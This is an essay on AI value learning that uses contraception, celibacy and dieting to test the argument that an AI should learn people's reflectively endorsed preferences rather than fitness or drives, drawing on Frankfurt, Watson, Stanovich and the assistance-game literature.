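# Acting against evolved drives: what it shows about the values an AI should learn

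## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A woman takes a contraceptive pill every morning. She learned at school that sexual desire evolved because ancestors who felt it left more descendants than those who did not. She wants sex but not a pregnancy, and the evolutionary history of her desire seems to her to have no bearing on how she should live.

Other people make a greater effort to act against their evolved drives. Monks and nuns vow celibacy, and dieters refuse cake while they are still hungry. Some writers cite such behaviour when arguing about which values an AI should learn. Researchers hope to build AI systems that learn what people value and then act on it, and somebody has to decide what such a system should try to learn. It could aim at whatever spreads a person's genes, or at satisfying drives such as hunger and lust. It could aim at *revealed preferences*, which an observer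 infers from a person's choices, whether or not the person approves of them. Or it could aim at *reflectively endorsed preferences* (endorsed preferences for short), which the person approves of having after considering them with relevant information. These writers favour endorsed preferences, arguing that people often side against their genes and appetites once they have thought about it.

### Fitness, drives and adaptations

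Biologists define an organism's *fitness* as its expected genetic contribution to later generations. *Inclusive fitness* adds the organism's effect on the reproduction of its relatives, which explains some traits that otherwise look like bad design. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an essay for Discover magazine, gives the example of a worker bee's barbed stinger, which pulls the bee's body apart when it comes loose. Genes for barbed stingers spread anyway, because the queen carries copies of them and the worker dies protecting her.

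An *evolved drive* is a motivation, such as hunger, sexual desire or the wish for approval, that natural selection favored because it tended to raise fitness in past environments. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* illustrates how little of our behavior a drive specifies. Evolution gave the blogger hunger, but he figured out for himself that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

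No one in that sequence aims at having descendants. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, stated the general principle that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. In a passage reproduced in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that natural selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to what a specific situation requires. Selection works through differences in reproduction over many generations. It left people with certain taste buds, which keep working the same way whether or not the result still helps.

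In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, explains how humans evolved to like sugar. One ancestor after another liked sugar, ate an apple and reproduced, until the whole population shared the liking. Sugar and fat were scarce then but are cheap now, and the same liking leads people to eat in ways that make them ill. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. The LessWrong Wiki adds that if taste tracked fitness, a person with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers nasty. People on such diets mostly still like cheeseburgers.

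Yudkowsky's essay also separates several things that the word "purpose" can refer to. A designer's plan caused a screwdriver to exist, but the plan is not inside the screwdriver, and a child who finds it may use it as a chisel. Likewise, a taste bud has a cause (generations of sugar-eating ancestors), a physical form (a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that reinforces behaviour) and present consequences (weight gain, perhaps fewer children). He leaves the question of what eating chocolate *means* to the eater's moral philosophy. He himself likes the taste, wishes chocolate did less harm, and would happily redesign either the chocolate or his biochemistry to keep the pleasure without the harm. Most people, on reflection, approve of enjoying food, sex and company, so a system that served their endorsed preferences would serve their drives much of the time too.

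In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines creatures that pursue fitness. They have sex only to reproduce, so they would not bother with it if it involved birth control. They give up candy as soon as it threatens their reproduction. Grandmothers babysit until they become too sick to contribute more than they consume, and then kill themselves. No human society resembles this, which is fair evidence that people do not pursue fitness.

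### Value learning and the assistance game

*Value learning* means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, statements and corrections, and act on the result. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) explains why anyone would want such an indirect method. If someone tells a very capable system to cure cancer, nothing in the instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Listing every exclusion by hand looks as hopeless as writing rules for spotting a cat in a video. Engineers instead train a cat recogniser on examples, and Soares considers a similarly indirect approach for values.

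Soares uses the example of contraception for a different purpose on the first page of his report. He warns that a machine may fully understand what its designers intended and still have no motivation to do it. His precedent is human beings, who do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent when they learn what natural selection "intended" sex for. This is too sweeping as a statement about everyone, since many religious people object to contraception because of what they think sex is for. But they believe the purpose comes from God, whom they consider wise and good, and few people would say that of natural selection. Soares's observation still holds for people who accept the evolutionary account and don't take it as a command.

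In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen separates how a machine learns values from which values it should learn. He borrows an example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a machine has the permanent goal of realising whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine has not read the description, but its guesses improve as it learns more about the person who wrote it, while its goal stays the same. The values described in the envelope are the *value target*, and a designer cannot work out what they should be by making the machine better at guessing them. Petersen treats choosing the target as a separate, ethical problem, and as the hardest of the three he discusses.

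*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the best-known formal version of the guessing, the *assistance game*, which has two players, a human and a robot. A *reward function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the human, and it depends on a quantity θ that stands for what she wants. At the start only the human knows θ, though both players know how likely each possible value is. On every turn both players observe the state of the world, choose actions and receive the human's reward. The robot therefore does well only if she does, which gives it a reason to find out what θ is. It does not adopt her desires as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning should learn that she wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

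In the worked example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A batch of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q* to the person, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to take the best immediate option would learn only that θ is below one half. If it began by thinking all values equally likely, its average estimate would now be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each herself, giving up 0.02 so that the robot makes 50 of each. In the solution they compute, she does this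 whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. So even in a toy case where the person has no inner conflict, what she would choose if left alone can be a poor guide to what she wants from a helper.

However, the game makes a strong assumption that the human has no inner conflict. It has a single reward function, θ never changes, and the human knows θ from the first move. The game's definition does not specify how she makes mistakes. The inference methods that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw on treat her behaviour as noisy pursuit of the reward function, so that she picks better options more often than worse ones. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve the game and relaxes the requirement that the human act rationally.

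If a dieter eats cake and wishes she had not, then under the noisy-pursuit assumption she has either shown a taste for cake or made a slip, and her regret has no special standing. If a designer instead defines θ as her endorsed preferences, her behaviour is the worst evidence about θ when she gives in, which is also when she might want help.

### Rebelling against the genes

The biologist Richard Dawkins popularized the idea that people can rebel against their own genes. *Memes*, the final chapter of the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* (Dawkins, 1976), ends with the sentence "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." A replicator is anything that gets copied. Dawkins meant both genes and *memes*, his word for tunes, habits and ideas that spread from brain to brain by imitation. Unlike genes, people can imagine the future and plan for it, and Dawkins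 thought this ability makes rebellion possible.

A gene for celibacy would normally die out, but Dawkins suggests that a *habit* of celibacy could spread if, say, unmarried priests had more time to influence their flock and so passed their religion on to more boys who later became priests. He offers this for the sake of argument, with no data. If something like it is true, though, a priest who defies his genes may only be doing what helps a meme spread. Dawkins saw this, and included "the selfish memes of our indoctrination" among the things people have the power to defy. Someone who sees a man refuse sex for life cannot tell from that alone whether he has thought it through.

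Steven Rose, Leon Kamin and Richard Lewontin complained that Dawkins had described behaviour as the product of genes and then brought in free will to escape the consequences. Dawkins replied in a note to the 1989 edition that genes exert a statistical influence on behaviour, which other influences can modify, override or reverse. He supposed that his critics had no trouble curbing their sexual desires when social life required it, and added that people rebel against their genes in a small way every time they use contraception.

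These examples from the note are different kinds of act. Someone who curbs a sexual desire acts against a drive, while someone who uses contraception satisfies the desire and prevents only the pregnancy. The word *override* is best kept for knowingly acting against an evolved drive that one feels at the time. By that definition, a woman on the pill who has sex is acting against her fitness but not overriding a drive.

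In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker likewise declared his independence from his genes. He called himself "a horrible mistake" by Darwinian standards because he was voluntarily childless, and said that he was happy to be that way and that if his genes did not like it, they could go jump in the lake. The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes* reprints the line, along with a remark that explains why evolved drives do so little to stop people from using contraception. Pinker suggests that if trees on the ancient savanna had borne birth-control pills, people might have evolved to find them as frightening as a venomous spider. There were no such trees, so people did not evolve that fear.

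Pinker's Discover essay makes the argument at greater length. People adopt unrelated children, go without food to buy heroin, and in India some sell their blood to buy cinema tickets. The theory that the brain maximises fitness can't explain any of this without far-fetched hidden benefits, such as celibate uncles raising large broods of nephews. Pinker thinks the theory is a misreading of Darwin. Genes cannot see the world or move muscles, so they can only build a mind with goals of its own. That mind also evolved among small bands of foragers, before effective contraception or readily available sugar. He warns readers against mistaking the "goals" of their genes for their own deepest and truest motives. People actually pursue health, lovers, children and friends, he says.

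Evolved drives make people want all of those things. Pinker argues against fitness as a human motive, but his argument still leaves evolved drives motivating people, and he seems content with that. In an interview hosted by the publisher Macmillan, he says that he and most people he knows have fewer children than they could, but denies that this is because anyone has "surmounted human nature". Contraception lets people act on some of their desires without the biological result that used to follow.

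The cognitive psychologist Keith Stanovich took the idea of rebellion further. *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) takes its title from Dawkins's image of people as machines built by and for their genes. Stanovich proposes that people can escape this role by judging their own desires and forming *second-order preferences* about which ones to have or act on. His version comes closest to the claim that AI researchers would need, because it addresses which of a person's conflicting desires should take priority.

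### The four premises

With these pieces in place, the argument for endorsed preferences runs as follows.

1. People knowingly act against their evolved drives or against their fitness.
2. What prevails when they do so is an endorsed preference, and not another drive, an outside constraint or someone else's choice.
3. Where an endorsed preference conflicts with a drive or with fitness, the endorsed preference better represents what the person values.
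4. A learning system can identify the endorsed preference from the evidence available to it.

Therefore, value learning should aim at endorsed preferences.

Premise 1 alone suggests that fitness is the wrong target, but it does not prove it, because people also knowingly act against things they do value, as a smoker does who cares about his health. But the smoker usually feels some conflict and often wishes he could stop, while the woman on the pill need not feel either way about the descendants she forgoes. Together with the biology of adaptation-execution, which explains why we would not expect fitness to have been anyone's goal, her case is about as strong as an argument from behaviour to values can be. There are exceptions, such as a fertility doctor Pinker mentions who inseminated patients with his own semen. A system that served this man's wish for offspring would be serving a preference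 he happens to have, and would still have no reason to pursue fitness for anyone else.

Rejecting drives as the source of an AI's values takes more argument than rejecting fitness. A designer could grant that nobody cares about fitness and propose a system that serves hunger, lust, comfort and the wish for approval. The woman on the pill is no objection to this proposal, since the system would supply her pills. The monk and the dieter are harder to account for because they act against drives they feel, but the designer can reply that another drive won. The dieter, for example, may want to be admired. Pinker himself describes a mind of many components, in which sexual desire competes with the desire for a trusting spouse and the fear of a jealous rival, so a man might stay faithful without having reflected on anything. Premise 2 has to exclude cases where one drive simply outweighs another.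 It also has to exclude the dieter whose doctor has locked the cupboard and the woman who takes the pill because her partner insists on it.

Even if the dieter really has thought about her life and decided against the cake, the designer can still ask why her thinking should count for more than her hunger. Someone who believes that people's actions show what they truly want, and that talk about higher aims is mostly self-flattery, will give the hunger at least equal weight. Premise 3 is the reply to this view. It is a claim about values, and it can't be established by counting dieters or monks.

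The four premises rest the case on what people do and what they approve of, wherever the approval came from. One could instead bypass premises 2 and 3 by dismissing the drives simply because natural selection built them. That would be an evolutionary debunking argument, which infers from the evolutionary origin of a belief or value that it lacks justification. This is risky for anyone who defends endorsed preferences, because the human capacity to reflect also evolved. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, contend that such arguments raise difficulties both for posing the alignment problem (how to give AI systems the right values) and for attempts to solve it.

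Premise 4 could fail even if the other three are true, in which case no machine could find the right target. Soares took this possibility seriously. Near the end of his report, he considered operators who want a system to do what they would want if they knew more and had more time to think. None of the methods he had already discussed, including inverse reinforcement learning, seemed to him powerful enough to learn what they would want.

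## What it means to override a drive on reflection

A hungry man on a diet walks past a bakery in the morning and does not go in. In the afternoon he goes in, buys a slice of cheesecake and regrets it before he has finished. In the morning he is acting against his hunger, and in the afternoon against his own view of how he ought to eat. Neither decision makes much difference to how many descendants he can expect to have.

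The argument for endorsed preferences has to distinguish these kinds of act, because each is evidence for something different. It also has to explain what overrode the man's hunger in the morning, which may have been a judgement he would stand by or just a stronger urge.

### Fitness, felt drives and considered judgement

An act goes against a person's fitness if it lowers her expected genetic contribution compared with something else she could have done, whether or not she knows it. An act goes against a felt drive if she is hungry, aroused, tired or lonely and does something other than what the feeling inclines her to do. It goes against her considered judgement if she has thought about what to do and acts against the conclusion she still holds, which philosophers call weakness of will.

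| Case | Against fitness? | Against a felt drive? | Against the person's considered judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the contraceptive pill | Yes, if she ends up with fewer children | No, she satisfies her sexual desire | No, if the choice was hers |
| Keeping a vow of celibacy | Yes, in most cases | Yes, if he feels sexual desire | No, as long as he stands by the vow |
| Choosing to have no children | Yes, in most cases | Only if the person also longs for a child | No |
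| Dieting | Hardly at all | Yes, hunger | No |
| A dieter's relapse | Hardly at all | No, he does what his hunger inclines him to do | Yes |

On this classification, the vow and the diet are overrides but the pill is not, so the pill is no evidence that people would put anything ahead of sex. Choosing not to have children may or may not be an override. A couple who have never felt any pull towards babies aren't overriding a drive by not having them. A woman who aches for a child but decides against one because of a hereditary illness is overriding a drive much stronger than a dieter's hunger, assuming that the ache is an evolved drive and not a wish she picked up from everyone around her.

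When the dieter relapses, he defies only his own judgement. An observer who inferred his preferences from his choices would conclude in the morning that he prefers to go without cheesecake, and by the afternoon that he prefers to eat it.

The fitness entries are the least certain in the table. A woman who takes the pill at twenty so that she can raise three children at thirty, with a partner she trusts, may lose no fitness. A man who donates sperm but uses condoms with his wife is even harder to classify, because the condoms lower his expected number of descendants while the donations raise it, perhaps far above the average father's. Neither habit overrides a drive, and the two seem contradictory only if we assume he has a view about how many descendants to have. He may have no such view if he donates for the fee or because he feels sorry for infertile couples.

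Adoption resembles contraception in this respect. Parents who adopt when they could have had a biological child instead give up some fitness, but they satisfy a desire to care for a child, which they can feel whether or not the child shares their genes. Adoption is admirable, but an admirable act need not override a drive. An adoptive mother who gets up exhausted at three in the morning to feed the baby does override her desire to sleep, as any other mother would.

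Suppose parents give a seven-year-old boy to a monastery, and he is still there at thirty. At seven, he has no sexual desire to override. At thirty, he feels sexual desire and does not act on it, but this is hard to interpret without knowing whether he could leave. If the abbot keeps the gate locked, the monk is celibate because the abbot decided it. If the gate is open and the monk stays because he thinks this is the best life for him, he looks much like a man who chose celibacy as an adult, except that the people who raised him also taught him what to think about celibacy.

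A woman who takes a drug that removes her hunger doesn't override anything at dinner, because she has no hunger to resist. Her decision to take it may still be as thoughtful as any dieter's. The philosopher Gary Watson observes in *Free Agency* (1975) that people can have a reason to get rid of an unsatisfied desire, since it causes suffering and gets in the way of other things. They can do this by satisfying the desire, or by other means such as tranquillisers and cold showers. An appetite drug likewise removes hunger without satisfying it.

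But someone who resists her hunger need not want to be without it. Watson describes the discomfort a person may feel when she imagines never being hungry and living on "insipid capsules". A dieter who felt this could sensibly refuse the drug and go on resisting cake, because she thinks an appetite is worth having even when she does not indulge it. A system that inferred from her diet that she was against hunger, and took it away, would have made a serious mistake about her values.

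### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*) gave philosophers terms for the difference between a judgement and a stronger urge. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or not do something. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have or not have some first-order desire. Frankfurt thought that only humans appear to have second-order desires.

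Frankfurt then noticed that "wanting to want" something is ambiguous. A doctor who treats addicts may want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better, without having any wish to take it. He might even make sure that he could not get any. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what actually moves him is in a different position, because he must already have that desire. Frankfurt called this second kind of wish, that a particular desire should be the one that leads to action, a *second-order volition*.

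A creature with no second-order volitions is a *wanton*, meaning it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act. Animals and very young children are wantons, and Frankfurt allowed that adults can be too, some more often than others. A wanton can be intelligent and plan carefully to get what it wants, and its desires can conflict.

Frankfurt illustrated this with three people who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should prevail. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he does not care which is stronger. The willing addict is delighted with his condition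 and would do what he could to revive his craving if it began to fade.

All three addicts take the drug, so we could not tell them apart from a record of their drug-taking. We would need other evidence, such as the unwilling addict's attempts to quit or what the willing addict does when his craving weakens.

Frankfurt wrote about people who fail to resist a drive, but his distinction also applies to people who succeed. Two dieters, for example, might both leave their cake uneaten. The first is hungry, but her fear that her friends will laugh at her is stronger, and she has no opinion about which feeling should govern what she eats. The second is just as hungry and just as afraid, but she also wants her concern for her health to decide what she eats, and it does. Both override their hunger, but only the second dieter's case supports the argument for endorsed preferences, and it gives little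 support unless an observer can distinguish her from the first.

Even she may not have an endorsed preference in the full sense, since that requires her to have considered the matter with relevant information. Frankfurt did not require this for a second-order volition. In a footnote, he allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. A teenager who saw one film about a boxer and now wants his hunger never to influence him has a second-order volition. Frankfurt also did not think that a struggle was necessary. Some people want to be kind and are kind without effort, so a person can act in accordance with a second-order volition for years without ever overriding a drive.

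### Preferences about preferences

Frankfurt wrote about desires, but decision theorists mostly write about preferences. Preferences are comparative, as the entry on *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone can desire a cigarette, but she prefers it *to* something else. The two disciplines that use the idea most disagree about what people compare. Economists usually have in mind bundles of goods, while most philosophers have in mind propositions, such as "I smoke tonight". The difference matters because "I prefer smoking to not smoking" is itself a proposition, so on the philosophers' approach a person can rank it against others. She can't do this if she is comparing bundles of goods, because a bundle can contain cigarettes but not a preference about them.

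Richard Jeffrey developed the idea in "Preference among Preferences", an article in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). Let *S* stand for "she smokes" and ∼*S* for "she does not smoke", and let "*A* pref *B*" mean that she prefers *A* to *B*. A smoker who wishes she did not want to smoke has these two preferences:

*S* pref ∼*S*

(∼*S* pref *S*) pref (*S* pref ∼*S*)

In words, she prefers smoking, and she would prefer to be someone who preferred not smoking. The two lines are consistent. Strict preference is asymmetric, which means that nobody can prefer *A* to *B* and also prefer *B* to *A*. She would break this rule if she held both *S* pref ∼*S* and ∼*S* pref *S*, but she holds only the first. In the second line, she ranks having the preference ∼*S* pref *S* above having the one she has. She is torn, but a theory of choice can describe her without treating her as illogical.

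The notation describes a relapse better than a successful override. Let *E* stand for "he eats the cheesecake". In the morning the dieter walked on, and if his first-order preference is whatever he chose all things considered, it was ∼*E* pref *E*. His second-order preference agreed with it. Both preferences would be written the same way for a man who had just eaten a large breakfast. The ranking records only the outcome of the dieter's competing motives, so it leaves out his hunger. Frankfurt's vocabulary describes an override better because it allows a person to have two conflicting desires at once, and so can include the hunger.

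The economist Amartya Sen arrived at the idea of preferences about preferences by criticizing his own discipline. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he attacked the assumption that people pursue their self-interest in every act, and contrasted two ways they depart from it. In *sympathy*, another person's suffering makes someone feel worse, so she has something to gain by relieving it. In *commitment*, she acts because she thinks she should, even if another course would leave her better off. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen describes how economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He says that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The human player in the assistance game is in much the same position, because she has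 a single reward function.

According to the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen credited the economist John Harsanyi with separating people's ethical preferences from their subjective ones, but pointed out that having two orderings doesn't help someone choose when they favor different options. Sen suggested ranking the orderings themselves.

An invented example shows what this adds to Jeffrey's smoker. A woman is choosing among steak, fish and lentils. She ranks them steak, fish, lentils by appetite; fish, lentils, steak by health; and lentils, fish, steak by her convictions about animals. She thinks it best to live by her convictions, next best by her health, and worst by her appetite. If she switches from steak to fish, she does something she approves of, though not what she thinks best. The description of the smoker cannot represent this partial success because it compares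 only two preferences. Most people who resist their appetites succeed partially, so any system meant to serve their endorsed preferences would need to be able to represent partial success.

### Valuing as an alternative to wanting to want

Watson agreed with Frankfurt that some of a person's desires are more truly her own than others, but disagreed about what makes them so, objecting that a second-order desire is only one more desire. He proposed instead that people have more than one source of motivation. They want some things because of appetites and emotions, which arise regardless of what they think, and other things because they judge them to be good, which he called *valuing*.

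He borrowed the idea from Plato and contrasted it with David Hume's view that people use reason to work out how to get what they already want, not to determine what they want. Plato thought that judging something to be good is itself a reason to want it and can move a person to act.

A person can desire something without valuing it at all. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson insists that these people place no value on the violence, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people do value what they desire but desire it more strongly than they value it, like someone who likes cake and wants more even though he thinks he has had enough.

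Watson applies this to two men who refuse sex. One has decided that celibacy will be the most fulfilling life for him. He sees some value in sex but more in celibacy, so he regards giving up sex as a loss worth bearing. The other thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work and believes he loses nothing by abstaining. If both feel desire and resist it, both are overriding a drive, and neither acts against his judgement. But they would probably want different things from a helper. The second man might welcome a drug that ended his desires, while the first might think it took away part of his sacrifice.

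In Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Her *valuational system* consists of these values and whatever else goes into her judgements about what to do all things considered. Her *motivational system* consists of whatever moves her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because if a supposed value never inclined her to do anything, we would have little reason to believe she held it. When they diverge, as in the afternoon at the bakery, her own motivation stops her from doing what she most values.

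Watson explains why an observer can't tell a person's values from his drives just by looking at what he wants. A man may want to eat because he is hungry, because he wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant. He wants the same thing in each case, and valuing differs from desiring in why he wants it. He may also value eating partly because he gets hungry, as most people value sex partly because they feel sexual desire. Appetites therefore need not conflict with a person's values, and may contribute some of the best things in his life.

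A motive that overrides a drive can also be independent of the person's judgement. Watson imagines a man brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, who no longer sees any justification for staying married but is still repelled by the idea of leaving. His aversion comes entirely from his upbringing. He may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about considering it, but he doesn't value staying married. The monk who entered the monastery at seven could be like this. If guilt keeps him from leaving even though he sees nothing in favour of the life he leads, then a trained aversion has overridden his sexual desire without his judgement playing any part.

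The disagreement between Frankfurt and Watson affects what a learning system should ask. On Frankfurt's account, it would ask the woman on the pill which of her desires she wants to prevail, while on Watson's it would ask what she thinks is worth doing, and why. Watson's account fits her better, because she has probably never formed a view about any of her desires. She thought about having a baby this year and decided it was a bad idea. Watson argues that most practical thinking is like this, and that people's second-order volitions follow from their judgements about what to do.

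Watson's account also gives more support to the claim that endorsed preferences should outrank drives. A bare wish about one's wishes might be a whim, like the teenager's about boxing, and it is hard to see why a whim should count for more than hunger. A judgement comes with reasons that the person can state and others can examine. But Watson admits that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have articulate conceptions of the good and coherent life plans. A system looking for such a plan in an ordinary person would often find some long-term aims and a few principles she would defend, with large gaps between them.

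### Bringing the two orders into agreement

Keith Stanovich connects this philosophy to the rebellion against the genes. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, looking back on *The Robot's Rebellion*, he describes genes and acquired memes as having their own goals, which they pursue through System 1, the fast, automatic part of the mind. A person has to use the slower, deliberate System 2 to pursue his own goals. System 2 lets him represent a goal he does not currently have and criticise his present goals from that standpoint, which Stanovich calls *decoupling*.

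The theory's usual examples are only loosely related to evolved drives. *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* uses a heroin addict who would prefer not to prefer heroin, Stanovich often discusses smokers, and Frankfurt writes about narcotics addicts. No one evolved a drive for heroin or tobacco, although both act on brain systems that did evolve. If a person overrides a craving for a cigarette, that is good evidence that people can resist a strong desire, but weaker evidence about how they regard hunger or sexual desire, which most of them are glad to have.

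*Stanovich on CEV*, a LessWrong post, reproduces several pages from Stanovich's book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* on *rational integration*, a term he takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) For Stanovich, a person has rational integration when her first-order and second-order preferences agree. People who lack it feel alienated from their choices, for example when they order a dessert an hour after promising themselves that they wouldn't. They can lack it without any weakness of will, as when someone with a lifetime's commitment to inclusion recoils at the sight of a disfigured person.

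Stanovich follows a smoker named John, who prefers smoking but would prefer to prefer not smoking. John can also ask himself which of these preferences he cares about more, and his answer is a third-order judgement. Suppose he sides with his wish to be rid of the habit:

[(∼*S* pref *S*) pref (*S* pref ∼*S*)] pref [*S* pref ∼*S*]

The smoker has now ratified his second-order preference, and Stanovich expects this to put more pressure on him to change his first-order one. He may join a quitting programme, see his doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If all goes well, he will eventually stop wanting to smoke, and his preferences will no longer conflict.

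But John might instead find that he cares more about smoking than about wanting to give it up. Then he probably won't take any of those steps. Over time, Stanovich suspects, he may lose his conviction that he ought to want something different, and his preferences will agree because he has become a contented smoker. Rational integration can therefore result from a change at either level, so agreement between a person's preferences doesn't show that she changed her desires to fit her reflective judgment. Sometimes it is better to change the judgment. A woman brought up to think that enjoying food is greedy might spend years wishing that she did not like cake, and she would be right to give up that wish once she decided that it was silly and was spoiling her dinners.

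Stanovich criticises philosophers who treat a person's highest-order preference as her true self. He prefers Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to repair a rotten boat at sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks to do it, and those might be rotten too. Similarly, a higher-order judgement could come from a meme that harms the person who holds it. Dawkins had a similar fear about religious indoctrination. On this view, someone who finds that her preferences conflict has good reason to think about all of them, and cannot assume in advance that the drive should go.

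The struggle also affects how consistent people's choices are. Theorists of rational choice usually require preferences to be *transitive*, so that someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with a stamp collector who prefers stamp *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with *A* and pays to exchange it for *C*, then *C* for *B*, then *B* for *A*. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

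Stanovich says that humans are often less rational than bees by standards like this one. A bee doesn't wish it had other desires. A person trying to change what she wants has unsettled preferences, so her choices can depend on the circumstances. She may refuse a cigarette after seeing the warning on the packet and accept one from a friend an hour later. An observer who treated this inconsistency as random error would discard some of the best evidence that she had thought about smoking.

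Not everyone examines their own desires. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), Stanovich distinguishes the ability to criticise one's desires from the motive to do so. Someone may be able to imagine wanting other things but never feel moved to ask whether he should. Stanovich credits the philosopher J. David Velleman with identifying this motive, as "the desire to act in accordance with reasons", and names it the *master rationality motive*. He expects it to help explain why some people seek rational integration more than others do, and he thinks preliminary research on related traits suggests that psychologists could measure it. If people differ widely in this motive, some will have few settled second-order preferences for a learning system to find, however good its methods are.

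### Four tests for a reflective override

For an act to support the argument for endorsed preferences, it should meet four conditions:

1. The person knows of the drive.
2. The person feels it at the time.
3. The person approves of resisting it.
4. The person would still approve with fuller information.

The first test requires knowledge of the drive, but not of biology. A fourth-century hermit in the Egyptian desert had never heard of natural selection, but he knew what lust was. A man who is restless every evening and keeps declining invitations, but does not recognise the feeling as loneliness, would fail because he has not taken a position on a drive he hasn't noticed. Someone who recognises a drive and also knows why it evolved, but still resists it, provides a little more evidence, because knowing the evolutionary history did not change her mind.

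The second test excludes the woman on the appetite drug, the seven-year-old boy and any celibate who feels no sexual desire. They may all be living exactly as they would wish to on reflection, but they faced no conflict, so their behaviour doesn't show which side they would have taken in one.

Approval is best understood in Watson's sense, as thinking that resisting is worth it and being able to give some reason. The approval also has to be part of why the person resisted. A man who believes in his diet but bought nothing at the bakery only because it was shut has not overridden his hunger. But outside pressure need not rule out an override. Frankfurt's willing addict takes the drug both because he is addicted and because he wants his craving to move him. Similarly, a nun may keep her vow partly because her order would otherwise expel her and partly because she believes in it. An observer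 would have to find out whether her belief would be enough without the threat.

The fourth test is the hardest to apply because it concerns what someone would think in circumstances that may never arise. According to the blog Rationally Speaking (2013), the philosopher Adam Elga holds that a suspicious origin does not by itself give a person reason to reassess a preference. On this view, the monk who entered the monastery as a child does not fail the test merely because his approval has a suspicious origin. A person does have reason to reassess a preference if she gets evidence against a claim on which it essentially depends, evidence that it goes against her real preference, or evidence that it is in tension with her other preferences and that she should resolve the tension in their favour.

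Elga imagines someone who discovers that an assassin has implanted in her a preference for drinking whatever glass of water is on her desk. She should reconsider drinking the water, because the assassin's involvement suggests that it is poisoned. The preference's origin matters as evidence about what acting on it will lead to. We can treat evolved drives the same way. If a man learns that his liking for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce, he has a reason to doubt that it is a good guide to how much he should eat now, though not yet a reason to think that sweetness isn't worth enjoying.

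So one should ask what the monk's approval of his celibacy depends on. The abbot may have told him that his family had died and that nobody was waiting for him outside. If they are alive, and he would leave on hearing it, his celibacy fails the test. If he would be glad of the news, visit them and come back, it passes. Whoever tells him should do so without threats or promises, so that he responds to the information and not to the person who brought it.

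A thorough enough upbringing could still make these tests unreliable. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from infancy, might have effective second-order volitions. They could know all about their conditioning and still approve of what it made them want. If the monk's teachers shaped both what he believes and how he weighs every piece of news, he might pass all four tests and still be carrying out their decision.

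## Contraception and chosen childlessness

Billions of people have limited the size of their families, far more than have ever taken a vow of celibacy. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) describes how, over the past two hundred years, people with very different religions, languages and economies have moved towards having two children or fewer. The average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen since the mid-1960s and is now close to 2.1, the level at which a population replaces itself. *Population decline* (Aitken, 2024) cites a forecast that 151 countries will be below that level by 2050.

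Animals generally have more young when they have more food, but people had fewer children as they became richer and better fed. Low fertility therefore seems to be the largest body of evidence for premise 1, that people knowingly act against their drives or their fitness. It mainly supports the part about fitness, since most contraception leaves sexual desire satisfied, and it does so only if small families leave fewer descendants in the long run.

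A birth rate can't establish Premise 2, which is that an endorsed preference prevailed. The same statistic includes a couple who talked about children for years and decided against them, a woman who never met anyone she wanted to raise a child with, and a man who has never been interested in babies.
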